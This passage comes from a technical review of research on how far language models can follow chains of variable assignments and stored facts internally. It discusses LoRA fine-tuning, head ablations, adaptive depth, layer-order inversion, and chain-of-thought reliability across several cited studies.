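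Early changes also worked better on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. A LoRA trained on these questions raised Qwen3-8B's score by 11.4 points at layer 6 but lowered it by 1.6 at layer 30. This is weak evidence of a relay on natural text, because most of the gain may come from something simpler than following longer chains. At layer 14, adding the same fixed vector at every position gained 7.8 points, almost as much as the LoRA's 9.3. On the assignment programs, the gap was much larger: after four loops, Ouro reached only about 7 lines with a fixed vector, compared with 27 with a LoRA.

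### Whether the change reveals an ability or teaches one

Jin and colleagues argue that pretrained models already have most of what they need to follow long chains. The best evidence is from OLMo-3-7B at different points in its pretraining. The researchers trained the same kind of LoRA on each checkpoint:

| Tokens of pretraining | 21 billion | 84 billion | 336 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach with the LoRA | 1.5 | 10.2 | 23.7 |

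Pretraining must have added something useful for following links, even though reach without the LoRA stayed below two lines throughout. If LoRA training had taught the whole procedure, it should have worked on the earliest checkpoint too. But after LoRA training, that checkpoint looked up single assignments with 99% accuracy and managed only 58.5% on two-line chains.

Experiments on the frozen heads are consistent with this. Removing ten heads that attended to parent lines in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy on 16-line chains from 89% to 53%, while removing ten random heads from the same layers reduced it to 83%. In Ouro, a LoRA applied only in the first loop was enough for the model to follow chains of about 25 lines. The later loops continued the relay without added parameters.

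But the unchanged models never ran a long relay. Before the LoRA training, several of the heads that made the longest jumps in Ouro attended no further than the parent line, so the LoRA changed what they did by changing their inputs. The training also used thousands of programs with correct answers. It is fair to say that pretraining supplied the heads and the basic step from one line to the next, while the LoRA training taught the model to repeat and lengthen that step. Whether this counts as an existing ability is partly a matter of definition, but a model's failure to answer immediately is poor evidence that its weights can't support the computation.

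The researchers also trained small looped transformers on assignment programs from scratch. These models learned a similar relay. In 108 of 165 layer steps, it advanced exactly as far as the heads attended. Most of the models with four to eight layers made jumps of two or three lines, while those with twelve layers moved one line per layer. This fits the pattern in the earlier small models, which seemed to work in parallel only as much as their depth required.

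### Why other tests found a longer reach

Muşat reports that large language models answered questions about chains of up to five equations almost perfectly. This seems to conflict with a median reach of 2.2 lines, but the tests differed in several ways:

| | Muşat | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Large language models, asked in plain English | Base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters |
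| Prompt | A list of equations, then a request to give only the value | A program that ends with `print` and `Output:` |
| Chains per prompt | 4 | 3 |
| Accuracy by guessing | 25% | 33% |
| Scoring | Samples answers until one is among the four values | Picks the most likely of the three nouns |

Both count a chain's length the same way. Muşat's test should be harder because it has four chains and because he scores a sampled answer rather than the most likely one. If a model gives the correct value 60% of the probability and splits the rest among the other values, it is right 60% of the time under sampling, but always right if only its most likely answer is scored. The explanation must therefore lie in the models or the prompts.

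The prompts may have helped a little. In his published example, the four variables assigned numbers are `a` to `d`, the four that refer to them are `e` to `h`, and so on, so you can tell from a variable's name how far down its chain it is, though not which chain it belongs to. Yet models also did well on five-step chains written as sentences, such as people who each live with the previous person. Better formatting made little difference to Ouro, which produced the right kind of answer after four solved examples but still reached at most 3.3 lines.

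The gap between Muşat's result and that of the 13 base models is more likely due to the models than to the wording of the prompts. Muşat discusses his models only as a group and doesn't give their sizes, but stronger models clearly follow longer chains. *Think Fast* (2026), which tests frontier models without letting them write out their reasoning, reports that the best ones reliably track five or six hops. If it counts hops in a similar way, that is close to Muşat's result and well beyond the 13 base models. Running Muşat's prompts on those base models would show how much the wording contributes.

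### Whether harder questions use more layers

A model could in principle answer easy questions in its early layers and use its later layers only for hard ones. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, tested for this with short stories about families. If John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories required two to ten hops and contained no distractors. The model must combine the relations rather than fetch a stored value, so the task isn't quite dereferencing.

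Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller models, the answers to easy and hard questions began to emerge at the same depth. In some of the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the answers to easy questions emerged several layers earlier. In patching experiments, information about a relation also left that relation's position in earlier layers when the story was longer. The researchers call this limited evidence of adaptive depth.

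These results are compatible with the short stretch of layers that Jin and colleagues found. Shifting a few layers forward or back would count as adaptation in the family stories, but it wouldn't let a model follow a chain of 20 lines. The logit lens also shows at which layers the model could state an answer, but not which layers connected the relations. For example, on ten-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning's intermediate layers gave the right answer up to half the time, but its final layer did so only 10% of the time and often gave a blank to be filled in instead.

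Fine-tuning made the use of depth clearer. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, either by updating all the weights or by training a LoRA on the attention weights alone. The fully fine-tuned models showed the strongest signs of using more layers for harder stories, but they did worse on stories longer than those in training. The LoRA models kept their accuracy at 11 to 15 hops. The fully fine-tuned models may have already spread the computation for familiar lengths across all their layers, leaving none for additional hops. But the longest stories also contained more sibling relations, which are easier to combine, so the test doesn't show that the LoRA models followed every link.

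### Chains of facts stored in the weights

A model can also follow a chain whose links are not in the prompt. For the question above about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the bridge (John Lennon) appeared in earlier layers than the final answer.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested questions with up to four hops on GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B. They took the vector at one token and layer, inserted it into a different prompt that asks the model to describe something, and checked whether the description named one of the entities in the chain. For questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly, the average first layer at which they could decode an entity was:

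| Hops in the question | First bridge, at the subject's position | Final answer, at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With four hops, the final answer appeared in an earlier layer than the first bridge. The researchers call this layer-order inversion and conclude that models don't always work through the hops in order. They propose that the model recalls likely answers at the last position, based on the wording of the question, and later attention layers select the best one.

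The evidence for inversion is weaker in GPT-J-6B. In the same unfiltered averages, its final answer never appeared before the first bridge, although it sometimes appeared before later ones. Being able to decode an answer early also doesn't show that the model uses it. Liu and colleagues disrupted early-layer activations near the end of the question, which strongly affected GPT-J-6B's answers but had much less effect on those of Llama3-8B, the model with the clearer inversion.

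Real facts are also partly predictable. If a question asks for a country's official language, "English" is a good guess before the model has identified the country. When a program uses random names, the model can't guess this way and has to follow the links. Layer-order inversion therefore doesn't conflict with the order that Jin and colleagues found.

Models that learned invented facts seem to follow chains of those facts in order. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied small looped models whose training covered such chains. The prompt gave only the starting entity and a list of relations. Over successive loops, probes could decode the entities in the order of the chain.

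Massoli and colleagues also showed that the model used these entities. Replacing the part of a vector that encoded one entity redirected later entities and the final answer. When the replacement encoded the same entity but came from a chain that had reached it by a different relation, the model still gave the original answer in over 99.5% of cases, as long as the remaining relations were the same. These models differ from Llama3-8B in their training, size and loops, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. Teaching Llama3-8B a set of random facts and repeating the decoding experiment would show whether inversion depends on predictable answers.

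### When the model writes out the steps

All these limits apply when the model answers immediately. If it first writes "`D` is `B`, `B` is `K`, `K` is apple", each written name starts a new pass through the layers, and the chain becomes a series of single lookups, as in the tree task. The base models in the assignment tests already handled single lookups well, with 98–100% accuracy on one-line chains.

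Even when a model writes out each step, small errors add up. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the model would complete a 24-line chain correctly about 79% of the time, compared with about 98% at an error rate of 0.1%. Writing out the steps means that chain length is no longer limited by how many hops the model can follow in one pass, but long chains still require very reliable lookups, which may be harder in a long program with many similar names.

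The benefit depends on what the model writes, not just on how much text it processes. In *Think Fast*, GPT-4o scored 43.8% on multi-hop lookups, adjusted for guessing. Repeating the question once added 5.5 points (confidence interval 0.6 to 10.6), but two to ten repetitions brought no clear gain. A repeated question doesn't contain the intermediate names, so the model still has to find them internally.

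Benchmarks that test chains in very long texts don't always show whether a model can follow a chain in a single pass. In the variable-tracking task of RULER, a set of long-context tests, the prompt hides assignments in filler text and the model must list every variable that has a certain value. Once the model has written one variable's name, it can use that name to find the next, so it can complete the list without following the whole chain in one pass. HashHop, from the company Magic, replaces the names with random strings. One version asks for the whole chain and another asks only for its end, and only the second requires the model to make all the hops internally. Long filler text makes even single lookups harder, so a low score on either benchmark may not mean that the model has trouble following chains.
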